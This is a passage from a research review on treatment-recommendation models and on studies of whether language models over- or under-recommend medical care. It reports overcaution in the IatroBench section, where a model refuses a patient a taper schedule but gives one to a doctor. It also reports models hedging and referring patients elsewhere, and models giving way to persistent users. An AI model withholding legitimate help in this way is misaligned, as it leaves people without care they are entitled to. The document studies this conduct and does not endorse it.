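Gottesman and colleagues also produced the opposite error. They trained a model that could decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. A model can therefore over-treat because of the options its developer gives it, regardless of the doctors' habits.

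One evaluation weighted past patients by how closely their treatment matched the policy being tested, and the no-treatment policy again scored best. The only patients who matched it were those whom doctors had not treated, and they were less ill to begin with. The learned policy's score was hardly more reliable. It depended on an average of 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data, and those patients stayed for about four time steps, compared with the usual 13. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

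Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to Jeter and colleagues in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that their own model benefited in the same way. They argued that a model with a strong bias of that kind would mostly recommend giving nothing, while theirs recommended more vasopressors than doctors used. They had also limited it to decisions that doctors made fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, patients had received its preferred treatment more than 5% of the time. They objected, reasonably, that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, had presented only one patient, and had left out everyone who did not get both drugs. That exclusion removed some of the hardest decisions, those about whether to start treatment at all.

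The reply is a good defense against the charge that the model withheld treatment, but a weaker defense of the estimate of 84.5. If a scoring method can rank "never treat sepsis" above the doctors, a high score from it is weak evidence for any policy that differs greatly from what doctors do. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that evaluation from past data is very difficult, and said the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

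The AI Clinician's developers had offered a second kind of evidence in 2018, which was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's advice. Gottesman and colleagues had already graphed mortality in the same way for random treatment and for no treatment, and both showed the same pattern. Most patients in the data received small doses and the sickest received large ones, so almost any policy that usually recommends a small dose will seem to match the survivors.

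The recommendations can also be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first policy only 26% of the time.

Researchers have since improved the model and studied how doctors use it. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents "AI Clinician II", which scored higher than both the doctors and the first version, again on past data. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examines how clinicians respond to such recommendations, and cites an estimate that models of this type could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians AI advice on difficult cases. It judged their choices against experts' ratings of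 each combination of doses, which avoids relying entirely on old outcomes. However, the experts may make the same mistakes as other doctors if they share the profession's habits.

### When leaving treatment alone is the habit

Conservative methods can also favour doing too little when trained on real records. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) studied 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, a doctor could leave the drugs unchanged, raise or lower the doses, or start a drug from one of ten groups. Doctors changed nothing at 64% of all visits, and at 51% of the visits where the patient's long-term blood sugar was above the 7% target.

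Nambiar and colleagues compared CQL with a version of Q-learning that has no conservative penalty. They also tried *resampling*, which draws repeatedly from the records so that rare decisions appear more often in the training data and common ones less often.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Stepped up treatment when blood sugar was above target | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 |
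| CQL | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 |
| CQL with the strongest resampling | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 |
| Q-learning without the penalty | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 |

In the Singapore data, Q-learning without the penalty almost never agreed with the doctors and kept proposing new drugs. The rare decisions there were mostly to start a treatment, and the unpenalised method treated too much. CQL stayed much closer to the doctors' decisions and stepped up treatment slightly less often than they did. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the untried option was to withhold treatment from very sick people, and the unpenalised method treated too little.

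Nambiar and colleagues concluded that a heavy penalty on unusual decisions can make a policy too conservative when poor decisions dominate the data. In their sepsis data, the most common decision was to give the lowest dose range of both fluids and vasopressors, which accounted for 27% of decisions. Resampling the data moved the recommendations toward higher doses. They were trying to correct undertreatment, but the same technique could make a model recommend stopping drugs more often if stopping were the rare decision.

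Resampling adds no patients, though. In the strongest version for diabetes, the rarest decision became 776 times as common as before. In the three-dose example, equal resampling would give each option about 333 records. The penalties c/√n would then be identical, and the rule would choose no drug, as it does when c = 0. But the 333 records of stopping would come from the same five people, each appearing about 67 times. A developer who resamples is overriding the rule's caution about rare decisions, and should have some reason from outside the data to think that the rare decision is better.

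The extra activity also came with more violations of one of the study's clinical rules, which barred starting sulphonylureas, a group of drugs that can push blood sugar too low, in patients over 70. CQL's recommendations complied with this rule 98.7% of the time, but only 93.1% with the strongest resampling. The gains in value were also estimated from past data, and in the sepsis test they were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

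Lowering α had a similar effect to resampling. With α cut to a tenth, CQL recommended stepping up diabetes treatment at 57.5% of the visits where blood sugar was too high, and its estimated value rose to 5.5. How much treatment the model recommends therefore depends heavily on a setting that no doctor or patient chose. A developer who picks α to match doctors' decisions will get a quite different model from one who picks it for the best estimated outcome.

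In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the stronger criticism that penalising only unusual decisions leads a model to imitate clinicians and prevents it from improving on them. The penalty also does not account for the conditions those decisions lead to. A series of doses that are each common could still bring a patient into a condition that the data barely cover, where every later estimate is unreliable.

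Their alternative, OGSRL, trains a "guardian" that checks whether each combination of condition and treatment lies within the well-documented region, and the model then looks for the best policy inside that region. The policy must also stay within separate safety limits based on medical knowledge, which can rule out a harmful treatment even if doctors often gave it. On sepsis records, OGSRL reduced estimated mortality by 78% compared with the doctors' decisions. It was not tested on patients to obtain that figure, and after the AI Clinician dispute such a large estimated improvement calls for suspicion.

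Conservative methods do not always imitate doctors. CQL disagreed with doctors at more than a third of the diabetes visits and about 70% of the sepsis decisions, and its estimated value was higher than theirs in both tests. In the three-dose example, a moderate penalty leads to the half dose, which only 9.5% of patients received. The concern about imitation is more justified where nearly everyone gets the same treatment. OGSRL would not help much there either, because its guardian also keeps the model within what doctors have done.

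### Policies that no one followed

Suppose every patient in a hospital's records took the sleeping tablet. Without it, they might have fallen less, or they might have slept so badly that they fell more. The records would be the same in either case, so a developer cannot determine from them which is true. A conservative method works roughly as if the patients would have fallen more without the tablet, while an unpenalised method may work as if they would have fallen less.

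A few exceptions are less useful when treatment involves many decisions. Suppose a developer wants to evaluate never giving a drug, using records from doctors who gave it at a random half of all time steps. Over 13 steps, the average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data, only one patient in 8,192 would go without the drug throughout. Real doctors don't choose at random, so that patient would probably be one who never needed it.

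A developer can instead build a model of how patients respond and use it to calculate what an untried policy would achieve. Gottesman and colleagues did this for their learned policy and got a value of about 70, although a value of 50 would already have meant that no one died. They advised staying with decisions that doctors had made often enough to evaluate, and using the models to find small changes that might be worth exploring. A hospital could follow this advice by halving some doses first, which would produce better evidence about whether to go further.

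*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, November 2026) proposed reporting a range where the records contain too little data. The paper examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive care unit that other researchers built from patient records using the AI Clinician's approach. ICU-Sepsis estimates a treatment's effect in a given state from the records only if doctors gave it in that state more than 20 times. Only about one in eight combinations of state and treatment meet this threshold, so the simulator uses made-up effects for the rest.

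The default setting assumes that a rarely given treatment works as well as the average of the common ones, while an alternative setting assumes that the treatment kills the patient. If treatments are chosen at random, the estimated chance of survival is 78% under the first assumption and 1% under the second. The estimate for the doctors' own policy falls from 78% to 42%, because doctors sometimes chose rare treatments too.

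Alif and colleagues proved that these two figures bound a policy's value. The lower bound always holds, because no outcome is worse than death. The upper bound holds only if rare treatments have "no hidden benefit", meaning roughly that they are no better than the average of the common treatments. If one policy's lowest possible value is above another's highest, the missing data cannot change which policy is better. Among comparisons that involved rare treatments, only 6.6% met this standard without the assumption of no hidden benefit, and 46.3% met it with the assumption.

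In the three-dose example, stopping the drug would count as a rare treatment if the minimum were set above 20 cases. Assuming no hidden benefit, the value of stopping would then lie between 0 and 0.72, the average value of the full and half doses. The half dose, at 0.74, would therefore count as better than stopping, even though the five people who stopped averaged 0.78. Without that assumption, the value of stopping could be anything from 0 to 1.

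In a hospital that over-treats, a developer who assumes no hidden benefit rules out the possibility they most need to investigate. Alif and colleagues write that a treatment's rare use "does not make it unsafe". Their wider range is the more honest report for a policy of doing less, but if it runs from 0 to 1, a doctor learns only that the records can't help.

The ranges also leave out ordinary estimation error. In simulations where Alif and colleagues knew the true effects of the common treatments, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. When they estimated those effects from a limited number of simulated patients, about one in ten was wrong. The ranges don't account for important patient facts missing from the simulator, either.

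A more elaborate simulator still has to extrapolate to treatments missing from the records. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines equations for the body's responses with a neural network trained on patient records, so that researchers can try any policy on simulated patients. If the equations are right, they may predict the effects of untried treatments better than the records alone. But a policy of doing less that succeeds in the simulator would still need a test on real patients.

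### A similar penalty in language models

When developers fine-tune a language model on human ratings, they often add a related penalty, which takes away some of the reward as the model moves away from the one it started as. If π₀(a) is the starting model's probability of giving answer a, r(a) is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

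π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/λ).

Kumar and colleagues use a formula of the same form in one version of CQL, where it defines the distribution μ.

Suppose the starting model proposes a test for some complaint 90% of the time and waiting 10% of the time. If raters' reward for waiting is one unit higher than for testing and λ = 1, fine-tuning raises the share of answers that propose waiting to only about 23%. To reach 50%, the reward would have to be about 2.2 units higher. As in the hospital example, an option that starts out rare needs a larger advantage to become the preferred choice.

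This penalty depends on how likely the starting model was to give an answer, a probability learned from its training text, and not on how many patients did well after waiting. Collecting more ratings will therefore not weaken it unless the developer also lowers λ. The penalty would also slow the model's drift toward testing if raters preferred answers that propose a test.

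## Whether language models recommend too much care

In October 2026, two medical journals published studies of language models that seem to contradict each other. In *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues reported that 24 AI systems all recommended more expensive care than doctors had ordered for the same patients. In *Annals of Internal Medicine*, researchers from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organisation, and Ben-Gurion University reported that six leading models usually advised against tests the patient did not need. On NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice, when a model's advice could have done severe harm, it was usually because the model had left something out.

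In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations in the Emergency Department* (2024), Williams, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 doctors' notes from emergency visits and asked the models whether to admit each patient, whether to order a scan and whether to prescribe antibiotics. GPT-4 was about 8% less accurate than resident physicians and GPT-3.5 about 24% less accurate, largely because both recommended these steps too often. Developers have since replaced both models several times, so the study mainly shows that the tendency to recommend too much care goes back at least to 2024.

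### Plans for 200 visits

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes how Aran and colleagues tested language models on 200 real notes from outpatient and emergency visits in the United States, with identifying details removed. Each model wrote a plan based on what was known when the patient arrived, and the researchers compared it with the treating doctor's documented plan. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the notes came from a public collection called MTSamples, and separate language models extracted the orders from both sets of plans. The researchers then priced the orders at 2026 Medicare rates.

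| Per visit | Treating doctors | Average of 20 general-purpose systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 |
| Specialist referrals | about $26 | about $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |
| New medicines | 0.59 | 1.14 |

Average costs for individual systems ranged from $209 to $599, so even the lowest was more than twice the doctors' average. Four of the 24 systems were built for medicine, and their plans cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the doctors' plans. The referral figures here are the totals minus spending on tests, and the counts of medicines come from *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors* (Yesil, 2026).

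Much of the extra testing came from the 133 of 200 visits where the doctor had ordered no tests. Each model added tests at between 45% and 79% of these visits. The most common additions were a blood count, a metabolic panel, a thyroid test, a cholesterol test and a measure of long-term blood sugar. A doctor could order these tests for almost any adult, whatever the complaint.

Aran and colleagues also tried telling the systems to hold back. Yesil reports that a prompt asking for attention to cost lowered the average to 2.5 times the doctors' spending, and one asking for a "parsimonious-but-safe" plan lowered it to 1.4 times. In dollars, the average fell from $314 to about $243 and about $136 respectively, so the stricter prompt removed about four-fifths of the excess. The systems can evidently write a much shorter plan when asked. These figures don't show whether they cut the right items,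 since a system could also reach $136 by deleting tests at random.

Some of the additions were good. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the doctor had omitted. The other additions weren't necessarily wasteful, because guidelines don't cover many reasonable tests.

The treating doctor's plan is also an imperfect standard. The true excess is larger than $217 a visit if these doctors over-tested, as the emergency doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study did with low-risk patients, and smaller if the notes left out orders that the doctor placed elsewhere. The $314 is the price of the care suggested in a written plan, and a doctor who read the plan might order only part of it. The study also did not follow patients to see how they fared.

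### Tests that guidelines advise against

The Clalit and Ben-Gurion researchers built hundreds of clinical scenarios around the Choosing Wisely campaign's recommendations on what doctors should not do, and collected thousands of responses. The American Board of Internal Medicine founded the campaign in 2012 to discourage low-value care, meaning tests and treatments with little or no benefit compared with their harms and costs. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the models correctly withheld unnecessary tests or treatments in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary ones in 0.6%.

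Both percentages are needed because a model that advised against every test would score 100% on the unnecessary ones but would also withhold all the necessary ones. The low rate of wrongly withheld care therefore suggests that the models distinguished necessary tests from unnecessary ones.

The models did much worse with two medical tests. For patients at low risk of heart disease, 28.3% of responses recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram. For patients with small thyroid nodules found by chance, 42.8% recommended an unnecessary ultrasound. Doctors also disagree about these tests. Dean Ariel, one of the researchers, said the models had mostly learned restraint from the medical literature and made mistakes "where we doctors ourselves hesitate".

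The models' advice is consistent where the literature is consistent and divided where doctors are divided, as one would expect if they learned from medical writing. But individual models differ widely, which the averages do not show. Guy Laban, another of the researchers, warned that chatbots could disagree sharply about identical cases, with rates of unnecessary testing ranging from below 10% to 80%. Leading models learn from broadly similar text, so much of this gap is probably due to what each developer did after that training.

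The study's method also makes restraint easier than it is in practice. Choosing Wisely publishes its recommendations, and the models were very likely trained on them. A scenario built around one recommendation hints at which test may be unnecessary. A model writing a plan from scratch gets no such hint and has many chances to recommend unnecessary care.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a patient needs no tests, and a model wrongly recommends any given test 5.4% of the time, the overall error rate in the *Annals* study. If it considers n tests and its mistakes are independent, the chance that its plan contains at least one unnecessary test is

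1 − 0.946ⁿ.

The chance of adding at least one test is 5.4% when there is one possible test, about 46% when there are 11, about 67% when there are 20 and about 79% when there are 28. A model that considered between 11 and 28 possible tests would therefore add at least one at 45% to 79% of visits, which is the range Aran and colleagues observed. The errors are not independent, since a blood count and a metabolic panel are often ordered together, and some of the added tests were useful. Still, a model can be right about 95% of individual tests and include an unnecessary one in most of its plans.

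### Severe harm and missing advice

NOHARM tests whether a plan could hurt the patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built it from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, each with ten variants that change details without changing the right answer. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the plan should include the action, 3 or less means it should not, and 4 to 6 means it is uncertain.

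The latest version of the study covers 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that always recommended doing nothing. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the language models.

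NOHARM measures restraint by *precision*, the share of a model's recommendations that the raters considered appropriate. *Recall* is the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. Suppose the raters consider ten actions appropriate for a patient, and a model recommends eight actions, including six of those ten. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. The benchmark also gives more weight to actions with more serious consequences. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, so by this measure they were better at avoiding wrong advice than at including everything important.

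A model could have high precision on this benchmark and still order many unnecessary tests. Wu and colleagues told the raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost. They acknowledge that many wasteful actions fall in the uncertain range, and an uncertain action never counts as a harm. Precision also covers only recommendations that match something on the list, so an odd test that isn't on the list wouldn't lower it.

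Some features of the benchmark raise the count of omissions. The automated grader was strict, and often marked an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might leave to the doctor. The cases all come from doctors who were unsure enough to ask a specialist, so they probably include fewer patients who needed nothing than an ordinary clinic would. These features are unlikely to account for the basic result, though, because an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed on its severity.

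Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 generalist doctors wrote plans for the same cases, with or without AI. The doctors did better with AI, but they left out many of the model's appropriate recommendations. Aran and colleagues rely on the clinician who has seen the patient to decide which suggestions to act on. The trial suggests that doctors do discard a lot of AI advice, including some that is useful.

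Gringras (2026) looked for harmful omissions more deliberately in *IatroBench*, which tested six models on 60 scenarios. In most scenarios, the clinically correct answer conflicts with the caution that developers train into models. In one, a patient has taken 6 milligrams of alprazolam, a sedative, every day for three years. His psychiatrist has retired, his family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and he has ten days of tablets left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so he asks how to taper.

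In all five graded responses, Claude Opus declined to give a schedule. It warned him about stopping suddenly, listed the danger signs and suggested several places where he might get an emergency prescription. When Gringras presented the same problem as a question from a psychiatrist, the model gave a schedule every time. That was not an ideal answer either, because ten days is too short for a safe taper from this dose, as the model pointed out.

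Each response got a score from 0 to 4 for harm by omission. Across five models, responses to patients scored 0.38 points worse on average than responses to doctors. A second, independent AI grader put the difference at 0.22. The gap is fairly small, and it is weak evidence about ordinary questions because Gringras kept most scenarios only if at least four models had been too cautious in pilot runs. The scores also depended heavily on which AI did the grading. One grader found some harm by omission in 551 responses, and the other found none in 477 of them.

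### The same plan under different standards

The studies differ in what they asked the models to do, what they compared the answers with, and what they counted as a mistake.

| Study | Task | Compared with | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aran and colleagues | Write a whole plan | The treating doctor's plan | Cost of tests and referrals |
| Clalit and Ben-Gurion | Respond to a case covered by a known rule | Choosing Wisely guidance | Unneeded care recommended, needed care refused |
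| Wu and colleagues | Answer a doctor's question to a specialist | Ratings by three doctors | Possible harm to the patient |
| Gringras | Answer where caution conflicts with need | One physician's reference answers | Harmful omissions and harmful advice |

Suppose a model reads about the 82-year-old woman who fell. It recommends a blood count, a metabolic panel, a thyroid test and a visit to a neurologist, but doesn't mention her sleeping tablet. If her own doctor ordered no tests, Aran and colleagues would record several hundred dollars in excess costs. Specialists rating the plan for NOHARM might rate the blood tests uncertain, which counts as no harm, and tapering the tablet essential. They would then record one severe error of omission.

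That omission is a failure to recommend *less* treatment. A plan has an error of omission when it lacks something it should contain, and the missing item can be an instruction to stop a drug. The finding that most severe errors are omissions is therefore compatible with models recommending too much care, and a developer who responded to it by making every plan longer might not fix the problem.

The alprazolam case is similar. The model gave the patient too little information and instead sent him to a pharmacy, a clinic or an emergency department, which all mean more care from someone else. Reluctance to advise can therefore be counted as withholding in one study and as high spending on referrals in another. In the cost study, the models spent about five times as much on referrals as the doctors did.

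The studies suggest that when language models write open-ended plans for ordinary visits, they order more routine tests and referrals than doctors do, and that at least some of these are unnecessary. The models are good at following clear rules against specific tests. They also leave out important things, and ordering extra blood tests does not make up for that.

### Whether the excess comes from doctors

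According to the argument's third premise, training on institutional records passes an institution's habits on to the model. The results of the cost study do not fit well with the simplest version of this idea. Doctors ordered tests at about a third of the visits. A model that reproduced their rate would have done the same, and one that made the most common choice for every patient would have ordered no tests. The systems recommended tests much more often than either. The notes are public, so some systems may have seen them in training, which should have brought their plans closer to the doctors'.

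The systems could still have learned the excess from other doctors, since nobody trained them on these clinicians' decisions. But most of their medical training text is probably not hospital records, and textbooks, journal articles and exam questions have their own bias toward completeness.

A textbook chapter on fatigue lists every possible cause and the test for each, but no doctor orders all of those tests. Suppose ten doctors each order two tests for a tired patient, and no two doctors choose the same test. A summary of their practice would list 20 tests. A model that learned from the summary could recommend far more tests than any of the doctors ordered, even if all of them had been restrained. Streiffer and colleagues' order recommender did something similar on a smaller scale, by listing every order with more than a 25% chance of being the doctor's choice.

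Published cases are also a skewed sample. Journals print cases of headaches that turned out to be tumours, but have little reason to print cases of headaches that went away. The literature therefore under-represents cases where waiting worked, much as prescribing data do. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that the medical systems did not show more restraint, since adding medical text would not correct a bias in that text. But the *Annals* results are evidence that it is incomplete, because the literature also contains warnings about over-testing, and the models had clearly learned them.

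### Ratings that reward thoroughness

Some of the excess care that models recommend may come from the ratings developers use to refine them, and increasingly from automated grading against lists of what a good answer contains. A rater can easily spot a missing test, but an unnecessary one looks like diligence, particularly if it is cheap.

The treatment threshold, H / (B + H), also applies to tests. With the earlier values of B = 10 and H = 2, it is 17%. A rater who treats unnecessary tests as almost harmless is in effect using a smaller H. If that H is 0.1, the threshold drops to 1%. A model trained to please such raters will order the test for nearly anyone who might have the disease.

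Scoring rules can have this effect even when they penalise useless recommendations. NOHARM combines precision and recall into an F1 score. Leaving the severity weights aside, this is

F1 = 2 × correct recommendations / (all recommendations + all appropriate actions).

The model in the earlier example made eight recommendations, six of them correct, and there were ten appropriate actions, so its score is 12/18, or 0.67. If it adds a ninth recommendation that is appropriate, the score rises to 14/19, or 0.74. If the ninth is not appropriate, the score falls to 12/19, or 0.63. The gain is twice the loss, so the addition raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one in three chance of being appropriate. In general, adding an action raises the expected score if its chance of being appropriate is more than half the current score.

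That may be a sensible trade where omissions are dangerous, but it's a poor one for a thyroid test that would probably come back normal. There is no sign that developers trained their models on this benchmark, and Wu and colleagues checked whether models had memorised its cases and found no evidence of it. But the experiment with prompts is consistent with the arithmetic. Asking general-purpose models for more complete answers raised their scores on NOHARM, while asking for sparing ones lowered costs in the study by Aran and colleagues. A developer who tuned a model to one of these measures could easily make it worse on the other.

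The penalties in safety training may be lopsided as well. Gringras compares them with malpractice law, which punishes a doctor for a missed test but not for an extra one. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania specialists in high-risk fields, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. If a developer punishes a model heavily for dangerous advice and hardly at all for unhelpful advice, the model does best by hedging and referring the patient elsewhere. Aran and his colleagues also compare the models' behaviour to defensive medicine. The comparison fits the behaviour, but the cause is unproven. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients, but found no support for this across five models.

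The $314 can't be explained by chatbots ordering tests to please patients, as some people suspect, because no patient in the cost study was asking for anything. Pressure from patients might matter in real conversations, but Gueta (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet, notes that the Clalit and Ben-Gurion researchers did not test how models respond to a patient who insists. Ariel told the site that models have become much better at holding their position when they recognise a danger, but that a user can eventually persuade them. Giving way can also lead to less care, because a caregiver may just as well press to skip a treatment. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a test of models that advise people caring for a patient, therefore classes each inappropriate answer as an omission, a commission or both.

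### No patient to examine

A doctor who orders no tests has usually examined the patient first. She may have pressed on his abdomen, watched him walk and asked a question whose answer made a test unnecessary. The systems in the cost study had only a page of text. Someone who has seen only the notes will more often be unsure enough for a test to be worthwhile, so some of the extra testing may have been reasonable.

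Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from the missing examination by giving the same pages of text to doctors who had never met the patients. If those doctors also wrote $300 plans, the missing examination would explain most of the gap.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) describes a trial at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. They liked the advice and changed their prescribing for more than half the patients. Doctors at the clinics, who also examined the patients, then judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians judged some of the plans from the notes alone.

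The academic physicians preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. According to the study, reviewers who work from notes can check only whether the record is internally consistent, and can't see what the health worker missed or chose not to write down. People who rate a model's medical answers during training normally have only the text too, so they may reward advice that reads well but adds little to the patient's care.

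### No price on a test

Doctors bear at least some of the burden of a test. It takes time, the patient may complain about the bill, and somebody has to deal with the result. For a language model, adding a blood count to a list only means generating a few more words.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows that a language model can spend less when tests have a price. It works through difficult cases step by step, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. According to Medical Economics, when it worked within a budget on 56 such cases, it found the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at a 19.1% lower cost per case. However, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which favored the system. It is more useful to compare the system with the model inside it, OpenAI's o3. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025)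 reports that MAI-DxO spent about 70% less than o3 did alone.

So a model's spending depends heavily on how developers set it up. However, these cases were diagnostic puzzles with definite answers, and a system can stop ordering tests once it finds the answer. Many ordinary visits have no such answer, and the right decision may be to accept not knowing why a patient has been tired for a week.

In the cost study, asking the models to consider cost removed about a third of the excess, while asking for a parsimonious plan removed about four-fifths. This suggests that overlooking cost is only part of the explanation, since otherwise the reminder should have done more. The models seem to default to long plans. That fits learning from thorough text and from raters who prefer thoroughness, but the prompts can't separate those two causes. The results do make the lack of an examination less likely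 to be the whole explanation, because an instruction adds no information about the patient, though it could make a model accept more risk.

### What changing the training text does

The most direct way to find out whether a habit comes from training data is to train similar models on different data. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) did this with nine small models, training each of three designs on three collections of text. One collection, HC4, was about health care, and the other two were general web text. Each model was trained on 89 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

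The researchers then gave the models cases of patients in pain and measured how likely each model was to name various drugs. Each case came in a neutral version and in versions that mentioned the patient's ethnicity, age or sex. For each group, they counted the drugs a model was significantly more likely to name than in the neutral version and subtracted the number it was less likely to name. A model that became more likely to name six drugs for older patients and less likely to name two would score plus four.

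The effect of the training text varied by patient group. For elderly patients, the models trained on health-care text tended to under-prescribe opioids, while those trained on general text tended to over-prescribe pain relief. For Black patients, the health-care models leaned toward over-prescribing and the general ones toward under-prescribing, mainly of drugs other than opioids. Models with different designs also behaved differently when trained on the same text. Maslenkova and colleagues did not establish why.

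This is the closest available test of whether medical text makes a model recommend more care, but it isn't very direct. The scores compare each group with a neutral patient, so they could have stayed the same even if training on health-care text had doubled the prescribing of painkillers to everyone. The models had at most 179 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, while current systems have many billions. Maslenkova and colleagues suspect that some of the effects would shrink in larger models.

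HC4 also contains no hospital records. It is nearly all research papers and abstracts, and clinical guidelines make up only about 0.03 billion of its 89 billion tokens. The study therefore supports the general point that prescribing tendencies depend on training text, but it does not show whether a model trained on a hospital's notes learns to over-treat as the hospital does. Researchers could test that by training one copy of a model on notes from a hospital that orders many tests and another copy on notes from a hospital that orders few, then comparing what the two recommend for the same patients.

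### Reluctance in moral dilemmas

Outside medicine, language models can lean strongly toward doing nothing. For *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave models and a representative sample of Americans the same realistic dilemmas. In some of these, breaking a moral rule would produce a better result overall. People often have an omission bias in such cases, but the models had a stronger one and usually endorsed inaction.

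Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, which people did not do, so a model could reverse its advice when the wording changed. If the same thing happened with medicines, a model might answer "no" whether a patient asked about stopping her sleeping tablet or continuing it. This is a guess, since the dilemmas were moral ones, but anyone who tests models on stopping drugs should ask the question both ways.

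Cheung and colleagues then compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both biases probably come from that training. This is better evidence about causes than anything in the cost study, because the comparison isolates one stage of training. The result suggests that a bias about acting need not come from the records or the text. Researchers could run the same comparison on medical plans by checking whether a model recommends as many tests before that stage as after it.

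A model can have this reluctance and still habitually order blood tests, because a blood test hardly looks like an act that could cause harm, while stopping a drug does. A model with a strong omission bias might order three tests for the 82-year-old woman, refer her to a neurologist and keep her on all ten of her medicines.

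## What trials of stopping treatment show

Some of the 82-year-old woman's ten medicines may still be helping her. Her hospital's records are a poor guide to which ones, because patients who stop a drug tend to differ from those who stay on it. In a *randomised withdrawal trial*, researchers recruit people who all take the same drug, assign about half of them at random to stop it, and follow everyone for the same length of time. Random assignment would split the dying patients, who made stopping look deadly in the earlier example, about evenly between the two groups. Stopping is also no longer rare, since each patient has about a 50% chance of being assigned to it.

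*Reduction of Antihypertensive Treatment in Nursing Home Residents* (Benetos and colleagues, 2025) describes PARTAGE, an observational study of nursing home residents aged 80 or over. Residents who took more than one blood pressure drug and had a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) below 130 died at twice the rate of the others. A model trained on those records might learn that the drugs kill people. But *Effect of antihypertensive deprescribing on hospitalisation and mortality* (Sheppard, Temple and colleagues, 2024) cites two observational studies in which people who stopped such drugs did worse, and a model trained on those would learn the opposite. Benetos, who worked on PARTAGE, told Smith in *De-intensify anti-hypertensives for nursing home residents with dementia*, a podcast for geriatricians, that the residents' other illnesses may have caused their low blood pressure,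 and he ran a randomised trial to find out.

### Getting medicines stopped

Some trials test whether a brochure, a pharmacist or a computer report gets medicines stopped, and others test how patients fare afterwards. A hospital needs both kinds of evidence, because an effective brochure would be a bad idea if stopping did harm, and evidence that stopping is safe changes nothing if doctors keep renewing the prescription.

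The EMPOWER trial (2014) mailed a brochure directly to patients about the harms of benzodiazepines, sedatives that many older people take for sleep. In *An educational intervention to reduce the use of potentially inappropriate medications*, Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues (2013) planned to assign whole pharmacies around Montreal at random, so that all customers of a pharmacy would be in the same group. *Use of the EMPOWER brochure to deprescribe sedative-hypnotic drugs in older adults* (Martin and Tannenbaum, 2017) reports that 303 long-term users aged 65 to 95 took part and 261 completed the trial. They received the brochure either immediately or after a wait. After six months, it had reduced inappropriate use by 27%, or about one person for every four who received it, according to *A consumer-targeted, pharmacist-led, educational intervention to reduce inappropriate medication use* (Martin,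 Tamblyn and colleagues, 2015), the plan for a sequel called D-PRESCRIBE in which pharmacists led the education.

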